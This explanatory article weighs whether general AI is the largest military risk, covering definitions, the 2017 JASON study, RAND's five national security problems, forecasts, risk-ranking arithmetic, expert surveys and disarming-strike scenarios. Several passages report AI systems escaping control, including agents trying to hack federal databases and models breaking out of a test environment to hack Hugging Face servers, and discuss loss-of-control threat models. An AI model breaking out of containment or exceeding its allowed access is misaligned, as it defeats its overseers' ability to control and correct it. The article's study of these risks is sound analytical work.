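# Is artificial general intelligence the largest military risk, and can moral guidelines be set before it exists?

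## What is general AI, and why do armed forces worry about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, including writing software, planning a supply route, reading intelligence reports and designing an experiment. A program that only finds tanks in satellite pictures is narrow AI, however well it does so. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The systems nearest to general AI are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, mostly for civilian customers.

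There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions measure different things, so a claim that AGI is ten years off means little unless the speaker defines the term. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes the White House science office's 2016 description of a "notional future AI system" at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes levels of skill from "Emerging" AGI, which equals an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman" AGI, which beats every skilled person. It also lists economic tests, including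 $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output. ChatGPT and Gemini are classed as "Emerging", so a weak form of AGI already exists by the skill standard, though plainly not by the growth standard.

American official language has recently added to the confusion. President Donald Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in an order he signed on 29 September 2026, according to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported both the order and an agreement with AI companies. A "Super Intelligence Force" followed in October, and its leaders include the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). In November the Pentagon's chief AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. The Pentagon said the office's mission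 had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that outside experts wanted the office to publish as much as it had under its old name. In technical use, superintelligence means a machine that outthinks the best human minds, and none of this renaming implies such a machine.

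Much of the argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons do not need general intelligence. A ship's gun that detects an incoming missile and fires at it by fixed rules can meet this definition. States disagree about how much human control a weapon should have. Human control requires that a person understands a use of force, decides on it and can stop it. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever technology is used. It requires attackers to spare civilians and to limit harm in proportion to the military gain. A moral guideline here is any stated rule about what people may build, deploy or delegate to a machine, whether or not it is legally binding.

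Armed forces already use narrow AI. The US military was using AI in operations in Iraq and Syria by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). In the autumn of 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for robotic and drone warfare, led by a four-star officer. By December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). In his speech, Hegseth attributed the spread of cheap precision strike to "superintelligence", cheap computing and commercial manufacturing. His use of "superintelligence" fits the new official usage, but drones of this kind rely on narrow AI, if they use AI at all.

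### The question enters defence planning

The Pentagon commissioned a study of general AI from JASON, an independent group of scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. The study, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, appeared in January 2017.

The most durable part of the study is its distinction between two meanings of "autonomy". The first is freedom of will or action. People set their own goals, and an AGI as JASON conceived it would do the same. The second is close to "automatic". Sensors supply data, and rules, possibly very complicated ones, determine the response. The weapons of 2017 were autonomous only in the second sense. JASON's examples included the X-47B, an uncrewed bomber, and ACTUV, an uncrewed vessel for tracking submarines. In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, JASON wrote that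 systems like these were "not even a small step" towards machines with goals of their own. JASON also warned that the Pentagon's phrase "autonomous weapons" might confuse the public about this.

Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* reports that JASON also called talk of an existential threat "uninformed" at best and traced it to dire predictions about one small research area. The rapid progress of those years came from deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples to give a suitable output for each input. In JASON's view, even the victories of Google's AlphaGo at the board game Go showed no breakthrough in general machine cognition. ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity* quotes the panel as seeing "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI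 "modest" and give substantial support to AI that helps people do their jobs.

JASON acknowledged that its evidence for this was narrow. Every briefing was unclassified, most came from academics, and none covered the Pentagon's own development programmes. The briefings were a fair basis for saying that no revolution in AGI research was visible in 2016, but a poor one for ruling out later advances. Other specialists judged differently within months. A report for Harvard's Belfer Center found it "speculative but plausible" that general AI, especially superintelligence, could threaten humanity's existence, according to The Washington Times (2017).

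JASON's worry about engineering has held up better than its reassurance. Researchers had not systematically studied how reliable neural networks were, how to repair them, or how well they would withstand attack. The panel doubted that the usual methods for verifying software would work on them at all, and thought this could be a roadblock, particularly for lethal systems. Armed forces can face this problem even if AGI is far off.

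JASON's doubts about AGI were ordinary for their time. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, recall that a decade ago few people believed AGI would emerge in their lifetime. Jim Mitre directs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, and in February 2025 he and Joel Predd published a paper on what they called the five hard national security problems of AGI. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, took the list to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that March. He asked the senators to imagine that a leading laboratory announces a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. What would the government do? Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. The full list runs as follows:

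1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly produce a capability that gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, such as a cyber attack so thorough that the victim cannot reply in kind.
2. Systemic shifts: as armed forces adopt AGI on a large scale, it might change what wins wars (whether hiders beat finders, for instance) and so move power from some states to others.
3. Empowered non-experts: AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.
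4. Artificial entities: AGI might act so independently that it counts as an actor in its own right, with loss of control at the extreme, where a system acts against the will of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.
5. Instability: the race to build AGI might itself bring on a conflict, through what rivals believe about the technology as much as through what it can do.

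Only the artificial entities on this list need autonomy in JASON's stronger sense. A wonder weapon can be fully under human control, as can a model that explains how to grow a pathogen or one that makes an army's planning ten times faster. Instability can arise without AGI, since a government may strike early if it thinks a rival is about to build it. JASON could therefore have been right about machines with their own goals and still have missed most of what RAND's researchers worry about. JASON also described AGI as pursuing long-term goals of its own, whereas Sarma and colleagues later chose to define it by measurable performance and leave goals out.

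Mitre's testimony lists things that might happen, without giving probabilities. He claims only that the emergence of AGI is "plausible" and that the consequences are large enough to plan for. Some of his points also weaken others. He cites the history of military innovation for the view that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first, which counts somewhat against the wonder weapon scenario, where the advantage depends on being first. According to NSI's account of his argument, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he also warned that progress on one problem could make another worse. In a video version of the testimony, Mitre urged the government to learn what the technology can do, since companies rather than the state are building it, and to prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead. He also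 wanted it to look for pathways to a wonder weapon. That search could itself make another problem worse, because a rival that learned of it would have one more reason to race.

Since then, general AI has become a fairly ordinary subject for security planners, at least in Washington. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants face an acute security or economic crisis that also signals a move towards a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through what it means. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a forum held in the US Capitol in September 2025 about what warning signs might mark the move to more general and more autonomous systems. *AI National Security Scenarios*, an expert workshop report, concludes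 that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. A defence bill in Congress also proposed a Pentagon steering committee on AGI, according to Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*.

### How near is it?

Frontier models now do work that the systems JASON examined could not. As a small example, language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of RAND's study of AGI forecasting, which is also a reason to read it with some care. Sarma and colleagues directed the models, checked the facts and revised the text. A less welcome sign of capability came in 2026, when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, went out of control and tried to hack into federal databases, according to CNN.

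Neither example shows how far off AGI is, and standard tests are of limited help. Leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years of release, because those models all score near the top. Test questions also leak into the data that companies use to train their models. JASON noted a related difficulty in 2017, that each AI success moves the boundary between AI and the AGI that people still hope for. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for concrete events instead. If AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners who assume that AGI is far away should revise that assumption.

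The forecasts gathered in the RAND study lie far apart, partly because they predict different things.

| Who forecasts | What they forecast | Estimate, as of early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of frontier laboratories and other forecasters | AGI | Within one to four years |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| AI researchers in a large survey | Machines outperform people at every task | Median of 2047 |
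| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | Median of 2116 |

The survey looks the most sober of these forecasts and has the most respondents, but its answers date from 2023 and do not account for AI models released since. Rephrasing a question can also move the result by ten to fifteen years. In a similar survey in 2022, the researchers put the first of the two milestones 13 years later, and full automation 48 years later, than they did in 2023. Laboratory leaders see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have investors to persuade. Nobody can yet say how well calibrated the markets and forecasting models are, because hardly any forecasts about AGI have come due.

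Almost every method of forecasting AGI has moved towards earlier dates over the past five years, and Sarma and colleagues give more weight to that trend than to any single predicted year. They do not think better definitions would end the dispute, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. They advise governments to prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

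## How can one risk be ranked above another?

Money spent on preparing for AGI cannot also be spent on other dangers. To call AGI the largest military risk is to compare it with nuclear war, pandemics and ordinary invasion, but "largest" is ambiguous. A danger can be large because it is probable, because it would do enormous harm, or because the harm would be irreversible. A planner with a budget also wants to know how much harm a given effort would avert, and the danger where effort averts the most harm may not be the largest one.

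### Size and priority

Analysts usually combine probability and severity into one figure, the expected loss:

expected loss = probability × harm

This is an average over many imagined repetitions, so a danger with an expected loss of a million deaths a year may well kill nobody for decades. Deciding where the next sum of money should go takes a further formula:

priority = reduction in expected loss ÷ cost

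The two risks below are invented, to show how the formulas work.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 million | 8 million |
| Cut in the risk from spending a fixed sum | One tenth | One hundredth |
| Expected deaths averted a year | 100,000 | 80,000 |

A is ten times as likely as B, but B is eighty times as deadly, so B's expected loss is eight times A's. If A's chance stays the same but B's yearly chance is below 1 in 8,000 (0.0125%) instead of 1 in 1,000, A has the larger expected loss. Probably no one can tell those two chances apart for an event that has never happened.

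The last row shows why the larger risk should not always get priority. B is larger, but the same money does more good against A, perhaps because A is better understood, so the next sum should go to A. Once planners have taken the cheap measures against A, further spending may do more good against B.

The comparison also depends on how much weight irreversibility gets, because almost 99% of humanity would survive A and could rebuild, while nobody would survive B. If planners count one later generation of 8 billion people as lost, B's harm doubles, the same spending averts 160,000 expected deaths, and B takes priority again. Some philosophers count every generation that might have lived. On that view, almost any chance of extinction outranks every other danger, however weak the evidence for it, and critics see this as a sign that the method is flawed. Its defenders reply that extinction would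 be that bad, and that the solution is better evidence about its probability. Giving irreversibility no weight seems wrong, since few people think extinction is only as bad as the same number of deaths spread over disasters from which humanity recovers.

Counting deaths is also a poor way to measure some of the harms that armed forces exist to prevent, such as conquest. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will stand between people and nearly all the information they receive, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Control could become centralised in this way without any deaths. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* reports that when a reporter asked President Trump about human extinction in September 2026, he answered that he had no such concern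 and worried about failing to "win AI". Both men disagree with people who fear extinction about how likely it is and also about which losses matter most, and better forecasts would not settle the second disagreement.

### Risks that overlap

A list of risks can count the same war twice. If a race to build AGI frightens one nuclear power into attacking another, that war belongs under both nuclear war and AI. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1%, and an AI race would cause one in five such wars. An analyst who enters 1% under nuclear war and 0.2% under AI, then adds them, gets 1.2%, although the chance of nuclear war is still 1%.

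Real forecasts have this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a May and June 2026 survey of its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting political and economic events) and members of the public. Panel members estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause and the chance of one related to AI. The median expert attributes about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a disaster without it. Others disagreed and considered the main dangers outside AI substantial in their own right.

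Some experts probably counted a nuclear war caused by AI as an AI risk. A nuclear specialist with the same beliefs could count it under nuclear weapons and get a very different ranking, so the 67% does not mean that nuclear weapons and pathogens make up only the remaining third.

An analyst can avoid counting a catastrophe twice by classifying it either by the weapon that kills or by the event that sets it off. The total is then right, but the choice of rule determines which danger looks larger. A better method is to ask how far the total risk would fall if one thing changed, for instance if no state raced to build AGI, or if no state kept missiles ready to launch within minutes. These reductions can overlap, which is a problem only if they are added together. The method also fits the priority formula, because a crisis hotline that stops an AI race from ending in nuclear war saves the same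 lives whether the war is classified as an AI risk or a nuclear one.

### What people have estimated

The philosopher Toby Ord published perhaps the best-known ranking in *The Precipice* (2020). His figures are his own judgement, and he warned that they could easily be wrong by a factor of three. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other extreme risks. They forecast alone and then in teams, and spent months trying to persuade one another. The tournament's organisers later set up the panel that answered the 2026 survey.

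The best evidence on what security officials think comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). It reports a survey of 111 people, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87% serve or have served in the US government, typically for about ten years, and nearly half of that group have worked in the Defence Department.

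| Who | What they estimated | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | AI that is not aligned with human values destroys humanity's long-term potential | Within 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | About 2% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (2026), if AI progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
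| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| US security officials and specialists (2026) | AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | 33% (median) |
| The same respondents | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | 2050 | 26% of them gave a chance of 10% or more |

Ord put the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, so by his measure AI is a hundred times more dangerous. He counts only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers, whether through extinction, permanent collapse or a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Planners who care mainly about deaths in their own century therefore cannot rely on his ranking.

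In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear weapons depended on the measure. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI about 2%. For extinction, they put AI at 0.38% and nuclear weapons at 0.074%. The specialists ranked AI as the greater risk on both measures.

By 2026 the organisers were asking for forecasts under different assumptions about the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. As the table shows, the experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Even the rapid-scenario estimate is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The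 two groups have different members, so this does not show that experts have become less worried, but four years of fast progress in AI have not clearly raised the estimates.

### Reading the officials' survey

The officials' median estimate of 33% for loss of control is the largest in the table and the hardest to interpret. Half of the respondents gave answers between 15% and 75%, and the answers bunched towards the two ends of the scale, so rather few respondents held a view close to the median. The question was about AI that operates outside human control, a broad category. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Cases range from a mild one, in which engineers shut down an AI agent a day after it breaks out of a test environment, to an extreme one, in which nobody can ever shut the AI system down.

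On the loose reading, the event may already have happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The survey had closed days earlier, so the disclosure cannot explain the officials' answers. On the strict reading, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report also called the risk unusually ambiguous, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026).

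Many respondents seem to think AI could escape human control without causing mass death. In their other answers, most put the chance that AI kills more than 10 million people by 2050 below 10%, commonly between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. An estimate of the chance of losing control is therefore a poor guide to expected loss without a second estimate of how often losing control would end in disaster.

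Press coverage of the survey emphasized how respondents' estimates of the risk compared with the risk they would tolerate. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above their own tolerance. But that majority comes from only the 56 of 111 respondents who gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of those, 45% chose a higher range for the risk than for their tolerance, 16% chose the same range and 39% chose a lower one. The majority is therefore about 34 people, less than a third of the sample, and only about 25 of them put the risk clearly above their limit.

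Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked which AI threats to national security were greatest. Adversaries' misuse of AI, for instance for cyber or biological weapons, was among the top three for 72% of respondents, and automated disinformation for 51%. The gradual surrender of human decisions to AI and security flaws in AI systems were each in the top three for 39%. When respondents ranked the dangers of AI within the armed forces, they gave the highest score to AI that speeds up operations beyond commanders' ability to control them. These rankings reflect respondents' worries, and a respondent may put misuse first because it is likely while thinking loss of control far more deadly.

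### The intelligence agencies' list

The official American ranking is quite different. In their annual threat assessment, published in March, the country's intelligence agencies (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) list their top concerns for the American homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI comes under "Technological Challenges", beside quantum computing. The agencies call AI a defining technology of the century, note its use in choosing targets in recent conflicts, and insist that people must keep control of it. They do not mention AGI and give no numerical probability for any AI danger.

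Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is more careful than its headline. It says that AI is far more prominent in the new assessment than in those of 2024 and 2025, and that the assessment treats AI as a factor in the other threats rather than a separate one. This avoids double counting but doesn't show how large AI's contribution is. The article also notes that the assessment has no meaningful discussion of AI disinformation, which drew much comment at the 2024 hearing and which the surveyed officials ranked second. By the time of the new assessment, the Trump administration had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation, so politics as well as evidence may affect what appears on such a list.

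The time horizon matters more than either. The agencies concentrate on the coming year. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid, which is about 0.2% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The harm from synthetic opioids can be seen without a forecast, since they killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025.

A rough calculation puts AI and opioids on the same scale. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, about 34 million people. If progress is slow, the experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%, which gives about 6,000 expected American deaths a year, far fewer than opioids cause. If progress is rapid, the chance is 1% and the expected toll is about 75,000 deaths a year, roughly double that of opioids. This compares counted deaths with guesses, and an actual catastrophe might kill far more than a tenth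 of the population. Still, AI can rank below or above opioids depending on how fast one expects it to progress.

### How far can such numbers be trusted?

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash because millions of drivers have crashed before. AI has never killed a tenth of humanity, so there is no base rate, or record of how often that happens. The usual way to check a person's forecasts is to see whether events they rated at 10% happen about a tenth of the time. Nobody can do that for these forecasts, and most of the forecasters will not live to see whether their forecasts for 2100 were right.

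One partial test of long-run forecasts is how accurate the same people were on short-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is limited evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because a person can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it will kill people. Across the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how much long-run risk they predicted, so the scores can't be used to decide which side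 to believe about 2100.

In 2022, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters'. Their median for extinction was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument hardly moved either group. Specialists know the technology, but people who think AI dangerous are also more likely to have become specialists in its dangers. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a year or so, often with good base rates, and that skill may not carry over to questions like these. The groups come much closer on smaller disasters. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62%, the superforecasters' 70% and the public's 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to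 be cyber attacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Past accidents and attacks give some guide to events of that size.

Selection affects the officials' survey as well. The researchers invited 350 people through their professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 55% of participants named technology or technology policy as a main field. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already think AI important, and that it represents no country but the United States. The results therefore cannot represent the views of officials in general. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also hosts a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Nothing suggests that the institute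 influenced the answers.

Differences in wording can make risk estimates hard to compare, even where selection is not a problem. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by the research group AI Impacts sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The median in the group's 2023 survey was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but the outcome was either extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and people could survive the latter. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) gives a chance of at least 10% for "catastrophic outcomes" within five years, based on the judgement of 272 experts. That is at least ten times the Forecasting Research Institute's expert figure for 2030, even assuming rapid progress, but much of the difference may come from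 what counts as catastrophic.

Individual estimates are even looser. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports three. Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI eliminates all humans within a decade at more than 10%. These estimates describe different events, so averaging them would be meaningless.

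Ranking risks by survey results can also mislead, because most surveys report medians, while calculating an expected loss requires the mean. If nine forecasters give 0.1% and a tenth gives 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. A planner who uses the mean would base the budget almost entirely on the tenth forecaster's estimate, which has no effect on the median.

### Choosing without good numbers

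Despite these faults, the estimates are worth keeping, because planners have to choose anyway. An agency that spends nothing on loss of control is acting as though the danger were negligible or the money useless, whether or not anyone has written down a probability. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) observes that policymakers' views of where AI is heading shape their priorities, often implicitly. If planners state an estimate openly, colleagues can at least challenge it.

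Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner make a similar point in their foreword to the officials' survey. They recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to continue. Compton had a firmer basis for his estimate than today's forecasters do, because his colleagues could calculate from known physics how much energy a burning atmosphere would lose, and no comparable theory exists for AGI.

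Even with poor estimates, planners can ask how wrong a number would have to be to change their decision. Suppose a disaster would kill 100 million people, and a measure costing $100 million a year would cut its probability by a hundredth. If the disaster has a yearly chance of 0.1%, the measure averts 1,000 expected deaths a year, at $100,000 each. If the chance is a hundred times smaller, each death averted costs $10 million, still below the roughly $13 million that the US Department of Transportation uses to value a life saved. Two planners whose estimates of the danger differ a hundredfold could therefore both approve the spending. However, the calculation also needs an estimate of how well the measure works, which for AGI may be as uncertain as the danger.

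Some governments plan with scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and a research centre brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives for the workshop that informed *AI National Security Scenarios*. Such exercises can show which preparations would help in several futures, but deciding which to fund first still requires some judgment of how likely each future is.

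The surveyed officials disagreed about how much risk to accept in return for American leadership in AI. About 35% set the limit below a 1% chance of catastrophe, 26% set it at 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that it may be more urgent to decide which actions to rule out regardless of the odds. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one who puts it at 30% could support the same prohibition, though they would still disagree about how much military advantage to give up for it.

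## Could general AI give one state a decisive advantage or start a war?

The military advantage a government would give up by holding back depends on what AGI could do for the first state to build it. In the extreme case, AGI would be RAND's wonder weapon and give that state a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of such an advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can beat its rivals in most kinds of fighting but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" no longer has to fear even those. Only a strategic monopoly would overturn the balance between nuclear powers, because that balance rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

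### From a lead in research to a weapon

A sudden advantage requires a small lead to grow quickly, and the cause usually proposed is AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a model that matches the world's best AI researchers, works 100 times as fast as a person and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A leader six months ahead would then make five years' worth of progress before its rival's own speed-up began.

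MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the argument to technology in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. They argue that once AI's contribution rivals the human one, a century of technical progress could happen within ten years. They expect faster progress in fields where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, such as computer science, than in fields that need expensive experiments. If so, AGI would improve malicious software well before it improved anything that has to be built and tested at sea.

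The lead might not last, however. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that dominance may depend on the size of the gap between two states rather than on who passes some threshold first. If AI capabilities came in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A state that has fallen behind can also steal the leader's model. Most observers rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-step scale, where five means withstanding the best-resourced state hackers. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model, so theft narrows the gap but may not close it.

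A state also has to manufacture the weapon, a stage the political scientist James Fearon stresses in his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Even with an excellent design, building and using a drone swarm takes factories, suppliers, trained crews and thousands of small decisions by people with different goals. Fearon suspects that AGI may matter most to whichever state uses it to make its defence industry far more productive. That would be a real advantage, but it would develop more slowly than one from a wonder weapon and be easier to see coming.

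### Could AGI remove a rival's ability to retaliate?

Mitre told the Senate about a possible "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts an old term, "splendid first strike", for a nuclear attack that destroys the enemy's whole arsenal. To disarm a nuclear state this way, AGI would have to find flaws in the networks that carry launch orders. The attacker would then have to get its software into those networks, keep it hidden, perhaps for years, and trigger it everywhere at once.

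The obvious defence is an air gap, which keeps critical computers disconnected from outside networks. Nuclear systems already have air gaps to a significant degree, and states could make them stricter. Some orders must still travel by radio, and Fearon suggests protecting these with strong encryption combined with random code tables printed on paper. Even a successful attack on communications would do only temporary damage, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim repaired its systems. Fearon admits he has no answer if AGI could blackmail or brainwash the people who run those systems, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five worst problems.

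Cyber weapons could do more against conventional forces. A state might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while, if its AGI removed every enemy intrusion from its own systems and disabled the enemy's communications and targeting. If both sides have such tools, neither can be sure that its own equipment will work. Fearon thinks this might make both slightly less willing to attack.

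Better reasoning alone would not find missile submarines, because it cannot make up for missing data. Light and radar penetrate seawater poorly, so an attacker would need other sensors across vast areas, good enough to detect a quiet submarine, and AGI that could combine their readings fast enough to track every one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "transparent ocean". They also list AI that tracks every mobile missile launcher on land. The attacker would then have to destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of bombs at nearly the same moment. Edward Geist of RAND, on whose book Fearon draws, argues that combining so many sensor readings may be more than any computer can do, and the defender can always make it harder by adding decoys. Submarines could also retreat to waters that hunters cannot reach. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put American submarines in Lake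 Superior, Russian ones in Lake Baikal and Chinese ones in Lake Qinghai.

A simple calculation shows how demanding a disarming strike is. If attacks on different targets succeed or fail independently, then:

chance of destroying everything = (chance of destroying each target)ⁿ, where n is the number of targets

| Targets | 95% success against each | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
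| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost nil | 5% | 74% |

If an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, at least one target survives almost two-thirds of the time, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy a country's largest cities. Failures with a common cause would change these figures, but the attacker could not measure by how much, since nobody can rehearse a strike on another state's real arsenal. As the first row shows, a state with ten launchers has far less protection than one with hundreds, so small nuclear powers have more reason than large ones to fear what AGI might do.

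Missile defence would have to stop whatever missiles survived a first strike, or the whole arsenal if the other side fired first. It would have to detect each missile, tell warheads from decoys and intercept nearly all the warheads, though nobody has been able to test such a system at full scale. A system that stops 99% of 300 warheads lets three through. The other side can add hypersonic missiles that change course at random, which even AGI could not predict. It can also smuggle in small bombs, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near ports. AGI might catch smugglers too, but a government would need to be confident that it had caught every one. Worries about American missile defence already appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

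If retaliation remains likely, even an enormous lead in other kinds of power is worth less than it seems. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

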